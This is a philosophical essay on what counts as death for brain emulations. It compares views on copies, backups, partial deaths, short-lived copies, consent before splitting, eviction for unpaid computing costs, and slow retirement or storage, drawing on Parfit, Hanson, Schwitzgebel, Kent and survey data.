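Suppose Mara and Mara-2 live separately for 40 years without backups. Mara-2 marries, changes profession and forgets much of what they once shared. The firm then erases Mara-2. Taken literally, the last-copy view implies that nobody has died, because Mara is still running.

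This is hard to believe, and Parfit thought that after 40 years a replica's survival would not be nearly as good as one's own. The distinction between types and tokens helps only if we know how alike two tokens must be to share a type. If they must match exactly, Mara would not survive forming a new memory. Walker acknowledges that replicas diverge almost at once, but he concentrates on the moment of their creation. If a rough match is enough, each woman may be similar enough to the young Mara to count as the same person as her, yet quite unlike the other woman.

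A defender could instead define the person by descent, so that everyone in the lineage is Mara. A thousand strangers with a common ancestor would then share one life, which would end only with the last of them. Or the defender could say that a copy becomes a separate person once she has diverged far enough. That is more believable in Mara-2's case, but the view then differs from the one-copy view only about recent splits. Aaronson's principle deals with the case more easily. Under it, erasing Mara-2 would be much worse than property damage, because nobody could restore her 40 years from Mara.

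### Two runs that never diverge

The last-copy view is most plausible when the copies have exactly the same experiences. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent imagines that researchers scan the brain of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, and run the rest of her life on several isolated computers. The programs, simulated surroundings and random numbers are identical, so every Alice has the same experiences to the end, and none knows about the others. Kent asks whether running her life N times is N times as good as running it once.

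Kent describes two reasons to doubt that repeating a life is worth as much as creating different ones. According to "replication futility", repeating the life adds no value. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker claim that N runs of one person, Alice, are worth less than N different people. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be a poorer creation than a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life, he would feel little more grateful on learning that they would run the same year many times.

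Parfit's discussion of division suggests the same conclusion. He insisted that having two successors is very different from having none, and he noticed that two lives would contain twice as many years. Yet he concluded that division is only about as good as ordinary survival. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit gave little weight to the number of copies.

Kent's question about creating lives also applies to ending them. If the second run adds nothing, switching it off halfway should take nothing away, since the other Alice will go on to have every experience it would have produced. Someone who believes there are two streams of experience will answer that one Alice has just stopped. But Kent raises the difficulty that it isn't clear how many runs there are. One could mentally divide every wire of a computer in two and describe the machine as two computers doing the same calculation, and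 the number of deaths should not depend on which description an engineer chooses.

Kent then supposes that a glitch briefly gives one pixel in Alice's vision a slightly different shade, with no later effects. A change this small should barely affect the value of the runs. This counts against Wiley's rule that two copies become two people when their states differ, at least if the rule implies that one pixel can turn a harmless shutdown into a death. Kent also asks whether someone could define a distance d(L, L′) between two lives L and L′, and use it to limit the total value of a set of similar lives. Lives very close together would be worth little more than one of them, while lives far apart would count separately. He offers no formula and doubts that one would be uncontroversial. But if value does vary smoothly with distance, there need not be an exact point between Alice's pixel and Mara-2's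 40 years when a surviving copy is no longer enough to make a shutdown harmless.

### An old backup

Suppose a fire destroys Mara at 70, along with every record of her except a backup from when she was 30. The firm can restart that backup, so on the last-copy view Mara has not died, even though the restored woman has never met most of the people Mara loved.

Merkle's definition does not settle this case, because only some of the memory and personality is recoverable. *Practitioner forecasts* similarly notes that nobody knows what percentage of a damaged brain's synapses can disappear before information-theoretic death, and that some memories might survive without others. *Defining Death*, a page on brain preservation, suggests counting the information that the person values. The answer would then depend on Mara's own priorities, and at 70 she may value the last 40 years most.

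In a related example, Walker would choose a complete copy of an unknown Shakespeare play in someone else's handwriting over Shakespeare's own manuscript with only the last two pages missing. If just the first two acts of *Hamlet* had survived, people would hardly say that the play was safe.

If a backup made at age 30 is enough for survival, it is hard to explain why one made at age five would not be. A person with a well-protected childhood backup could then hardly ever die, whatever happened to the adult.

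### What people judge

Surveys can show how many people believe that a person goes wherever the information goes. In 2020 the philosophy database PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. Its *Survey questions* included "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Only a random sixth of the participants had to answer this question, although others could choose to. According to its *Survey Results*, a little over half of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and a little over a quarter towards survival.

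Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly divided, with 40.1% accepting or leaning towards death and 35.2% towards survival (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The teletransporter is probably the better guide to restoring an emulation, because she has already left her biological brain and will wake on much the same kind of machine. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a majority of philosophers is likely to be right, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth.

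People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts* reports replies from 22 of the 46 people in the field who were invited to take part. Asked whether an ideal emulation would be genuine revival for them, with continuity of experience, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and people who doubt that revival is possible are less likely to enter the field. The paper also cites a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Wording may affect such answers, so *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* deliberately includes overlapping questions.

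These surveys concern whether one emulation could continue one person. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) comes closer to the last-copy view, because its participants had to think about an original and a copy together. Identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C. People's judgements would be intransitive if they believed that one person could become two different people and be identical to both. Earlier researchers had found such judgements. In one study, about a man whom a teletransporter had copied to two planets, 70% of participants said that he hugged his mother on one and his wife on the other.

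In the first experiment by De Freitas and Rips, 350 online participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% said they were the original, and the other 13% chose "both". When the scientists killed the original before the copy woke, 11% said they were the copy and 13% chose "both". The remaining three-quarters or so did not identify with the copy, even though it was the only one left.

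Describing what it felt like to wake up as the copy changed participants' answers considerably. A second experiment kept the same copying procedure but told participants that it felt as if they had switched bodies and had just been in the original's place. With the original dead, 29% now said that they were the copy and 32% chose "both". In a third experiment, 176 participants read this description and then read that the original had been brought back to life. The share who said that they were the copy fell from 32% to 16%. Of those who had first chosen the copy, 41% now chose "both" and 23% chose the original.

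The results were different in a scenario where a man called Derek disappeared and two copies of him appeared elsewhere. 62% of participants said that both copies were Derek. In a second group, 57% said that both could get into bed with Derek's wife. In the last experiment, 103 people were asked to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26% felt that they were two consciousnesses. The others imagined a single consciousness, for example one that looked at a split screen or switched back and forth.

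De Freitas and Rips conclude that people think of a person as a single individual even when they answer "both". The evidence is mixed. The fall from 62% to 57% is small, and De Freitas and Rips acknowledge that people can believe in things they cannot picture, such as four-dimensional space. When the story described the copy only from outside, few people regarded it as themselves while the original was alive, which counts against the last-copy view. But many who read what it was like to wake up as the copy identified with it even after the original had been revived. When the original was dead, the same description raised the share who identified with the copy, either alone or together with the original, from 24% to 61%. Because the description changed these judgements so easily, they are weak evidence about who has survived.

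Asking emulations might not help much. One respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, be enthusiastic too. If emulations one day say they don't mind losing a copy, this may only reflect who volunteered to be scanned.

### Three more of Mara's events

On the last-copy view, the only death among the six events is (e), in which a disaster destroys every copy and backup. It counts as one death, rather than two as on the one-copy view, unless a year apart was enough to make Mara and Mara-2 different people.

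In event (d), both backups disappear while Mara runs, and nobody has died. But on this view (d) is more dangerous than the accident in (b), which destroys a running copy and leaves two backups. If another accident destroys Mara before the firm can save her again, only Mara-2 will be left, and Mara's survival will depend on whether someone who split off up to a year ago still counts as her. Fight Aging!'s *More On Risk and Information-Theoretic Death* quotes a writer who calls duplicating a person perhaps the most logical way to make information-theoretic death very unlikely. That would give a last-copy believer a reason to value Mara-2 as insurance.

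Event (c) is not a death, because Mara and her backups remain when the firm ends Mara-2. *Practitioner forecasts* interprets Hayworth's position as possibly permitting the deletion of a branch as long as the memories persist. Mara still has most of Mara-2's memories, but not those from Mara-2's separate year. Aaronson's principle would put the deletion somewhere between property damage and murder. The firm could have avoided nearly all the loss by saving Mara-2 on her last evening, and she would then have been no more dead than Mara is in (b).

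## Losing the time since the last backup

Events (b) and (c) have the same structure, although one is an accident and the other a decision. In each, a running copy ends at a time t₁, and everything it remembered up to an earlier time t₀ survives elsewhere. In (b), t₀ is midnight and t₁ is 6 p.m. In (c), t₀ is the split and t₁ comes a year later. Only the copy's experience between t₀ and t₁ is lost.

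In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An emulation would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire before the day was over. The end of a spur is also event (c), but t₁ may be only an hour after t₀.

All these cases involve a death on the one-copy view, and none do on the last-copy view. On the degree view, how complete a death is depends on how much of the person disappears, so losing 40 years is a serious death and losing an hour is a very slight one, if it is a death at all.

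### Partial deaths

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, said in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. But an emulation might take a fatal risk and then return from a backup without its latest memories. He called such events "partial deaths" and thought that they "do not seem as bad".

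In event (b), the accident may hurt Mara, and restarting her doesn't change that. Her experience stops and then resumes from an earlier point, with her memories and character almost entirely intact.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) contains a more detailed case. Shriya and Alaleh are conscious AI persons with robot bodies and humanlike minds, though they are not emulations of anyone's brain. They back themselves up once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh tells her about the main events she has missed, and Shriya will have to retake her knitting course.

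Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game in which a character dies and the player goes back to the last save point. He thinks it is so unlike ordinary death that it needs a different word. Still, five months is not trivial, and he wonders whether Alaleh should mourn them or think of Shriya as having amnesia. He also considers older backups. If Shriya had been unable to afford one for ten years, she would return at 25 instead of 35. If her last backup was from age five, the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one and would probably grow into a very different person. That would be "much more like death", so perhaps death is a matter of degree.

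The degree view fits this series better than either of its rivals. The one-copy view implies that Shriya dies in all three versions, while the last-copy view makes it hard to say that she dies in any. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, Holden Karnofsky invents an uploaded woman called Alice, who fears death partly because there would no longer be anyone like her in the world. A backup from five months ago removes that fear almost completely, but one from early childhood hardly reduces it.

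Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to treat (b) and (c) alike. If somebody had started Shriya-2 in a duplicate body immediately after the March backup, she would have lived alongside the first Shriya until August, as Mara lives alongside Mara-2. The actual case differs only in that Shriya-2 started later. Shriya-2 makes this point to avoid punishment for something the first Shriya did in July, but it applies equally to the first Shriya's loss, which is five months in either case.

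The delay does affect the future, however. The restored Shriya goes home to Alaleh and continues more or less the life that the accident interrupted. If she had been running since March, she would have a separate life by August, and nobody would take up the first Shriya's. Mara-2 is in that position in event (c). She may have made friends and plans during her year, and Mara has no particular reason to adopt them. Measuring a partial death only by the past that disappears overlooks this effect on the future.

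The forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* makes a blunter objection. It describes a man who backs up his mind before rafting on lava and then dies in an accident. The backup doesn't help the man in the fire, and his death doesn't seem partial to him.

Someone who holds the degree view can agree that his stream of experience has stopped completely. He can still say that he survives in part as a person, meaning as the memories, character and skills that will be back the following week. This reply assumes that a person can survive in part, which the one-copy view denies. In *What counts as death*, Karnofsky describes what it is like to accept this assumption. He thinks his self is constantly being replaced anyway. If somebody split his brain and combined each half with another person's brain, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers,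 but less than about himself an hour from now. Because his concern comes in degrees, he doesn't need to decide whether either of them would be him.

### The share of a life

The simplest way to put a number on a partial death is to divide the experience lost by all the experience the copy has had:

share lost = (t₁ − t₀) / A

Here A is the copy's age at t₁, and all three quantities are in experienced time. A 35-year-old has lived for about 306,800 hours, so losing 18 of them means losing about 0.006% of her life so far.

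| Age of the backup | Experience lost | Share of a 35-year life |
|---|---|---|
| From midnight, as in Mara's accident | 18 hours | 0.006% |
| From five months ago | 5 months | 1.2% |
| From age 25 | 10 years | 29% |
| From age five | 30 years | 86% |

If Mara-2 is also 35 when the firm ends her, losing her separate year in event (c) counts as a 2.9% loss. The loss in event (e) is 100%. It is zero in events (a), (d) and (f) because no experience has disappeared, although Mara might never be run again after (f).

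The share depends heavily on how often an emulation can afford a backup. If accidents happen at random times, the average loss is half the interval between backups. For Shriya's yearly backups that is six months, so her loss was fairly typical. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. An accident would then erase two and a half minutes on average, or about one part in seven million of a 35-year life.

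These figures are a poor guide to how bad the loss is. The share is 1.2% whether the five months contained little more than a knitting course or included the birth of a child and a change of religion. Schwitzgebel imagines that Shriya-2 sinks into unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a Shriya-3 from an earlier backup will be happier. He asks whether this is suicide. If the depression lasted a few months, they would count as a very small loss by this calculation, but they may have changed her more than the previous ten years did. She also wants to lose those months, so even a perfect measure of how much she had changed would not show whether the change was worth keeping.

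Age also distorts the figures. Losing the last ten years removes 29% of a life at 35 but only 14% at 70, and it isn't obvious that the older person has lost half as much. A five-year-old has lived 14% as long as the 35-year-old, but she has much less than 14% of what makes the adult recognisable. She has no profession and has yet to meet nearly all of the adult's friends.

A deeper problem is that people forget most of their lives without dying. By the age of 40, Shriya might have remembered almost nothing about those five months even if she had never jumped out of an aeroplane. If losing memories is a partial death, everyone is partly dying all the time. Karnofsky might accept that. Others can reply that a day's effects usually outlast the memory of it. Most adults can read, for example, though few remember learning to. Restoring someone from a backup removes those effects along with the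 memories, so it takes away more than ordinary forgetting does.

This suggests comparing states instead of counting hours. The loss would depend on how much the copy at t₁ differed from the version that survives, much as Kent considered measuring the distance between two lives. Such a measure would have the advantage of giving a dull year less weight than an eventful one. It would also account for Mara and Mara-2 having lived in the same world that year, where they may have learned some of the same things.

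The same measure could also apply to a backup that is recent but faulty. Schwitzgebel thinks that small errors are surely acceptable, because people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day. If the errors were huge, the restored person would resemble Shriya but not be her. Between these extremes, it would make little difference whether a change in her values came from a missing year or a damaged file.

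Nobody knows how to calculate the distance between a mind and its last backup. Schwitzgebel lists personality, values, memories, habits and skills as things that matter, but doesn't say how to weigh a lost skill against a lost friendship. Comparing the raw numbers that describe two brain states wouldn't help much, since an ordinary night's sleep might alter more of them than the news of a bereavement. Small differences may not matter until they add up to a different person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that it isn't clear whether identity "degrades continuously or discretely" as copies grow apart.

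### The party you won't remember

For more than 20 years, Hanson has compared short losses to getting too drunk to remember a party. In his 1994 essay, he imagined an emulation making a copy for a venture that could pay off well but would probably fail. If it failed, the copy would run out of money, and somebody would have to "evict" it from its brain and body. Many people would refuse to make the copy because they dislike the idea of dying that way. Others might think it not much worse than forgetting the party, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copying.

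*The Age of Em* discusses what counts as death under the heading "Defining Death", in the chapter "Farewells". Hanson summarizes the chapter as saying that emulations would think of a copy they make that ends after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember", and would not consider its ending a death.

In his 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson replaces the alcohol with a drug. You take it at the start of a party, knowing that you will never remember the evening. Towards the end, you could think that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of this, or that you will go on tomorrow and simply not remember it. Hanson predicts that a short-lived copy, facing the same choice, will take the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct", but because it helps emulations get along. In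 another talk, also called *The Age of Em*, a partygoer with the first attitude wonders how she got herself into this and thinks about rebelling.

Replacing alcohol with a drug matters because someone who takes the drug has agreed to forget the evening, while people who drink too much seldom intend to.

Hanson is predicting what emulations will believe, and he says openly that he is leaving questions of identity aside. But if the comparison is also supposed to show that they would be right, the argument has to be something like this:

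1. Forgetting an evening is not death.
2. Ending a short-lived copy leaves someone with the same memories and the same future as forgetting the evening would have done.
3. No other difference between the two cases matters.
4. So ending the copy is not death.

Almost everyone will accept that forgetting an evening is not death. The claim about memories and futures is also roughly true, at least for short tasks. Hanson assumes that people will know how to copy, erase, pause and speed up emulations but not how to edit them, so nobody can give the original the copy's memories. The original may be better off than the partygoer, because she spent the evening doing something else and has no gap in her memory.

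*Book Review* (2016), a review of Hanson's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the same attitude from the copy's side. If a thousand other copies of you exist, never waking up again would seem like handing the work back to one of them. According to the review, it hardly matters whether this is true, since the emulations who believe it will be the ones who volunteer. That may be right about who will do the work, but it doesn't show whether the volunteers die.

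The argument becomes less comfortable when the lost evenings add up. In the 2017 talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each day, a thousand copies of him actually did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Over 20 years, about 7.3 million copies ended. Each lost two hours, but together they lived about 1,660 years that nobody remembers, or 83 times the 20 years the plumber remembers.

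On the one-copy view, 7.3 million people have died over this leisurely career, while on the last-copy view nobody has. Someone who holds the degree view has to decide whether small losses add up. The forgotten hours total about 33 lives of 50 years each, but few people who accept the degree view will think the arrangement is as bad as killing 33 people of that age. The plumber still has nearly everything each copy had, and the lost hours were much alike. It seems better to use the share lost to measure how much one ending matters to one person than to add it up over millions of endings.

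The comparison also weakens as tasks get longer. Forgetting everything since the age of five might count as death, even though forgetting an evening does not. Hanson's argument therefore applies much better to a spur that lasts an hour than to Mara-2. Applied to a year instead of an evening, it implies that ending Mara-2 is about as bad as a year's amnesia, which most people would regard as a serious injury.

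### What a forgotten evening leaves behind

The claim that no other difference matters is the hardest part of the argument to defend. The partygoer's latest state has a successor, because she goes home, falls asleep and wakes up in the same brain. The copy's latest state has none. If an arrow means that one state develops into the next, the two cases look like this:

Forgetting: before the party → end of the party → next morning

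Ending a copy: before the task → end of the task, and separately, before the task → next morning

In both cases, the person who wakes up remembers only what happened before. But the woman lived through the party, while the original never experienced the task.

A person who takes a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, can come about as close as a human can to restarting from a backup. At the right dose, the drug stops people from forming new long-term memories. According to *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic*, someone on such a drug can still follow what is happening and recall what they already knew, but they won't remember anything new for more than a few minutes. The post proposes putting a person in a situation for a minute or two, waiting five minutes for them to forget it, and then repeating it.

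Restoring someone from a backup differs from making them forget because it also removes their tiredness. By the tenth repetition, the drugged person may be tired or hungry, even if they believe it is the first. *Book Review* describes an emulated surgeon who avoids this. She sleeps for one night, and her employer saves her state in the morning. Whenever she begins to tire, she finishes the operation, the employer deletes her, and a fresh copy from that morning does the next one, so she never has to sleep again. But nobody would think she had lost something precious along with her tiredness.

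Sedation also shows that forgetting an experience doesn't cancel it. A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers described a patient who presumably felt an instant of terror as a scalpel cut into her eye, but didn't remember it because of her medicine. The philosopher Amy Kind (2005) replied that the patient really was terrified, since the medicine only made her forget the experience. Likewise, if a copy spends its only hour in pain, the pain is real whether or not ending the copy is a death. Hanson's comparison therefore gives us no reason to care less about what happens to a copy while it is running.

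Parfit's sleeping pill example gives some support to the claim that nothing else matters. By his standard of psychological continuity, the man who forgets half an hour and the copy that ends are in the same position, even though the man's brain carries on. Accepting this could lead someone to stop fearing the end of a copy or to start fearing the pill. Since people take such pills without dread, the first response seems more natural.

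We can also turn one case into the other in small steps. Suppose Mara goes to a party after taking the emulated equivalent of the drug. In the morning she doesn't remember it, but she is tired and perhaps a little fonder of someone she met there. Now suppose a stronger version leaves only the tiredness. Next, suppose that at the end of the party the firm resets her entire state to what it was beforehand, on the same machine. Then suppose the firm instead loads the earlier state into a second machine and switches the first one off. Finally, suppose it starts the second machine before the party rather than after, so that Mara has sent a short-lived copy to the party.

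On the one-copy view, she survives the stronger drug but dies when the firm resets her, because her latest state then has no successor. Yet the only thing the drug left and the reset removed was a little tiredness, and it is hard to believe that a life could depend on that. The degree view avoids this problem because she loses very little at any step.

A defender of the one-copy view can answer that the view never depended on the tiredness. After the drug, Mara's mind in the morning develops from her mind at the party, even if the party left few traces, whereas after the reset it comes from a file. The steps show that this difference can exist when the two outcomes are almost identical, but not that it is unimportant. Someone who already cares about a particular stream of experience will therefore reject Hanson's comparison, while someone who cares about memories and character will find it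 convincing. The comparison is more useful to the second group, who can conclude that they should mind the end of a short-lived copy about as much as forgetting the same length of time.

### Agreeing before the split

Choosing to forget suggests another defence of short-lived copies, namely that they agreed to end. Suppose Mara agrees at noon to let the firm copy her, have the copy check accounts for an hour, and then erase the copy. At one o'clock, the copy says she has changed her mind.

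There is a case for holding the copy to the agreement, since she remembers making it and knew what it meant. Mara could not get out of a promise an hour after making it by saying she was now somebody else. If the copy is as much a continuation of the woman who agreed as Mara is, the promise seems to be the copy's too.

This depends on who existed at noon. If Lewis was right that a split involves two people who shared their earlier life, both of them agreed. If the split created a new person, the copy never agreed to anything, and her apparent memory of agreeing is no more binding than a false memory of signing a contract.

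She also knows now, as she didn't at noon, that she is the one who will end. A careful emulation would agree to a split only if she were willing to wake up in either role. But she could be willing to take that chance and still not be willing to accept the result. *Book Review* mentions a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies of one emulation pool their savings, and then all but one of them, chosen at random, disappear. With a thousand copies, the survivor ends up a thousand times richer, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of being the survivor. This is an excellent deal if they all think of the survivor as themselves, but otherwise each has agreed to a 99.9% risk of death. Comparing the loss to forgetting a party is little comfort to them either, because copies who have worked apart for decades stand to lose those decades.

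Some agreements don't bind people even when there is no doubt about who made them. A patient who has consented to an operation can usually refuse it on the day, and a volunteer can leave a medical experiment. Live Science raises the question of whether an emulation could volunteer for very painful or lethal experiments, on the understanding that someone would delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current views on self-experimentation would rule this out, though Sandberg notes that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed over time. Suppose that halfway through the experiment, the copy asks the experimenters to stop. Only she knows how much it hurts, which the person who agreed had to guess.

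A copy who refuses has already changed in the one respect that matters, however similar she otherwise is to the Mara who agreed. This complicates the degree view, on which we might expect earlier consent to lose its authority gradually, since the copy is almost exactly the same person after an hour but may have little in common with her after 40 years. The refusal is also evidence that Mara's consent was badly informed from the start. Nobody is better placed than the copy to report how Mara would feel if she were about to end, so if the copy objects, Mara probably misjudged at noon how she would feel.

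A copy might keep the agreement for other reasons. The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) is about a man whom other people can run as software, on terms that an earlier copy of him set. Each new copy keeps to those terms partly because whoever started him can slow him down or delete him. He also wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, which will be easier if his copies have a long record of keeping their word. The threat of deletion is useless against a copy who will end in an hour anyway. Concern for reputation might still influence her, but only if she cares what happens to the other copies after she has gone.

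Hanson thinks emulations who can veto copies will feel a stronger sense of owning their existence, which gives them some protection before the split. A copy who changes her mind later needs a different kind of protection. Hanson's short-lived copies may retire instead of ending, and he expects retirement at a slow speed to be very cheap. The firm could offer this to any copy who asks, without having to settle whether her consent at noon still counted, though somebody would have to keep paying for her computer.

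## Losing the means to run

An emulation that nobody attacks or erases can still stop running if the bills for its computer, electricity and cooling go unpaid. A human who runs out of money can beg or eat less for a while, but an emulation's experience ends as soon as its computer stops. Its last state can stay on a disk for as long as somebody looks after the disk.

On the livelihood view, an emulation is dead, or as good as dead, once nobody will pay to run it. How often that would happen depends largely on what emulations can earn.

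### How wages fall to the cost of a computer

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse and job, and the copy would start from scratch. If she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, she may agree as long as the copy's wages would make its life worth living. If wages are high, she may agree even if the copy has to take out a loan for its own computer and body and repay it from its earnings.

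Suppose hardware, energy and cooling cost $100 a year, contract lawyers earn $1,000, and this lawyer would find life worth living on $150. Each copy is a trained lawyer from its first day, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories build computers and lenders pay for them. Every extra lawyer pushes the wage down a little, but she and her copies will keep agreeing to more copying until it is close to $150. By then there are more lawyers than ever, a large share of them her copies, and many lawyers who wanted higher pay have lost their work.

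A few people like her are enough to push wages down, because those who accept the lowest pay make the most copies, and lenders who want to be repaid will look for more people like them. Wages can't stay below the cost of running a mind, since nobody could live on them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He thinks such workers could be poor without being hungry, ill or in pain. But they would have little to spare, and a lawyer earning $150 a year couldn't pay for her computer if her wage fell by more than a third.

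Governments could prevent this by limiting copying, though Hanson thinks they would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. A more serious problem is that employers may not hire emulations at all. Hanson assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, but AI has already advanced too far for that to be a safe assumption. If ordinary software can do a lawyer's work for $20 a year, no emulation can earn $100 by doing it. Emulations would then have to live on savings, charity or public support.

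### Eviction

When a copy can't pay, the lender takes back its computer, which Hanson calls eviction. Carl Shulman, in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), describes it as being "legally killed for inability to pay debts". He imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, offer to do the work for less. Teaching the new language to every Alice would be wasteful when a lender can train one emulation and copy it. Google will therefore evict the Alices, and something similar will eventually happen to the Bobs.

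Shulman asks whether the Alices would accept losing the means to run without resisting. They might turn to politics or violence, and other emulations who expected the same treatment would have a reason to join them. He thinks that if whole lineages did submit, somebody must have very powerful means of controlling them.

In his reply, *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, Hanson argues that people with ordinary personalities have often lived in poor societies that accepted killing unproductive slaves and old people. Lenders could also make revolts less likely by introducing better workers gradually, so that fewer copies faced eviction at once, or by arranging for other copies of the same person to own the hardware and switch it off. Some might have to guarantee each borrower a minimum retirement, perhaps "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". Hanson expects societies that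 manage without such guarantees to have a competitive advantage. He adds that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman answers that people who don't yet exist can't take part in the deal.

The historical comparison may show that a society could tolerate evictions, but it doesn't show that the evicted survive, and Hanson doesn't claim here that they do. Still, eviction need not destroy anyone, since the lender wants the computer back and Alice's state could be stored cheaply on a disk. She dies in the usual sense only if someone also erases her, though lying unused on a disk may itself be a kind of death.

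### Living slowly

Even emulations with good jobs would eventually need something to live on besides wages. Hanson expects their minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, until they can no longer compete with younger ones. They could then end, go into storage, or retire and run slowly. He calls slow retirement very cheap, which is true per calendar year but misleading about the cost of each year the emulation experiences.

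The two main costs are computing and memory. Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that if Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but roughly the same amount of memory. Let s be an emulation's speed as a fraction of human speed, c the yearly cost of computing at human speed, and m the yearly cost of memory. One experienced year takes 1/s calendar years, so:

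cost per calendar year = c × s + m

cost per experienced year = c + m/s

When an emulation's speed s falls, its bill per calendar year falls almost in proportion. The cost per experienced year doesn't fall, and at very low speeds it rises, because the emulation has to pay for memory however slowly it runs.

Slowing an emulation down therefore saves little below a certain speed, roughly where computing and memory cost the same. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses Grace's figures for current technology to put this base speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. The table uses the middle estimate and a cost of $100 a year at human speed, which is also the figure in *Book Review*.

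| Speed | Cost per calendar year | Calendar time for one year of experience | Cost per experienced year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $100 | 1 year | $100 |
| One-thousandth | 10 cents | 1,000 years | $100 |
| One-millionth | 0.01 cents | 1 million years | $100.01 |
| Base speed, one ten-billionth | $0.00000002 | 10 billion years | $200 |
| Storage | $0.00000001 | Never | No experience to pay for |

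Slowing down can still help someone with savings, because it gives the money time to earn interest. In an example from *Book Review*, an emulation has $10, which would pay for about five weeks at human speed. If she invests it at 1% a year instead, it earns 10 cents a year, exactly what she needs to run at one-thousandth speed indefinitely. A year of experience still costs $100, but she pays for it out of interest over 1,000 years and keeps the original $10. If she were stored instead, the $10 would grow to $100 in 231 years, and somebody could then run her for a year at human speed.

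The drawback is that she has to survive the wait. At one-thousandth speed, she needs a century to experience the five weeks she could have bought immediately. If a disaster destroys her computer before then, she will have experienced less life than if she had spent the money at once. Hanson acknowledges that civilization's instability limits how long slow retirees can expect to live. *Book Review* predicts a war within what they would experience as a couple of minutes.

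To an emulation running at base speed, 1,000 years of history would seem to take about three seconds. Grace remarks that "immortality looks a lot like dying", and calculates that someone who had been running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Hanson thinks that faster emulations would come to see slow ones as ghosts, because slow ones would be poorer, know less about events, take a long time to answer and be easy to ignore. Since speed costs money, "being more alive" would depend more directly on having money. This is a plausible prediction about status, but speed is a poor measure of life. Two retirees running at the same slow speed could have an ordinary conversation, and an hour of experience would feel as long to them as to anyone else. Halving a retiree's speed halves how much she experiences per century but doesn't make any of it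 fainter, and her experience stops only if her speed falls to zero.

### Stored and never run

A stored mind has lost nothing yet. If somebody restarts Mara after 200 years, she will have missed the events of those years but will still have every memory she had when the firm stored her. If nobody ever restarts her, it is much less clear whether she has died.

In the medical debate about organ donors, a loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it, and permanent if nobody will, even if somebody could. If death has to be irreversible, Mara isn't dead while her disk is readable and somebody could run its contents. This is close to the last-copy view, which relies on information-theoretic death. If a permanent loss is enough, and nobody ever restarts her, she died on the day the firm stored her.

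That second standard makes her present condition depend on the distant future. Suppose the firm stores Mara and a colleague, Tom, in the same rack on the same afternoon. Two centuries later, a historian restarts Tom, but nobody ever restarts Mara. By that standard, Mara was dead throughout those 200 years and Tom was not, although their disks were in equally good condition and no examination could have shown which of them was dead. Doctors seldom face this problem because they largely control what happens in the few minutes that matter, but a hosting firm can't know what its successors will do in 200 years.

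Requiring death to be irreversible avoids this problem, but the firm could then store a million customers, never run any of them again and truthfully claim that none of them had died.

A third answer comes from philosophical work on suspended animation. DeGrazia's remark that a frozen human "seems neither alive nor dead" fits a stored emulation even better, because freezing damages tissue and an exact record has no damage to repair. Human embryos frozen for years in fertility clinics aren't growing, but people don't usually call them dead, since some become children after thawing. On this view, something is alive only if it is active, and dead only if it has lost the capacity for activity. A stored emulation is inactive but keeps that capacity, whatever anyone later decides to do with it, so Mara and Tom are in the same condition while both are in storage.

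I think this is the best description of a stored mind, but it doesn't show how bad storage is. If nobody ever runs Mara again, storage takes away as much of her future as erasure would have. Storage is better only because somebody might restart her, so its advantage can be large or almost nothing, depending on how likely a restart is.

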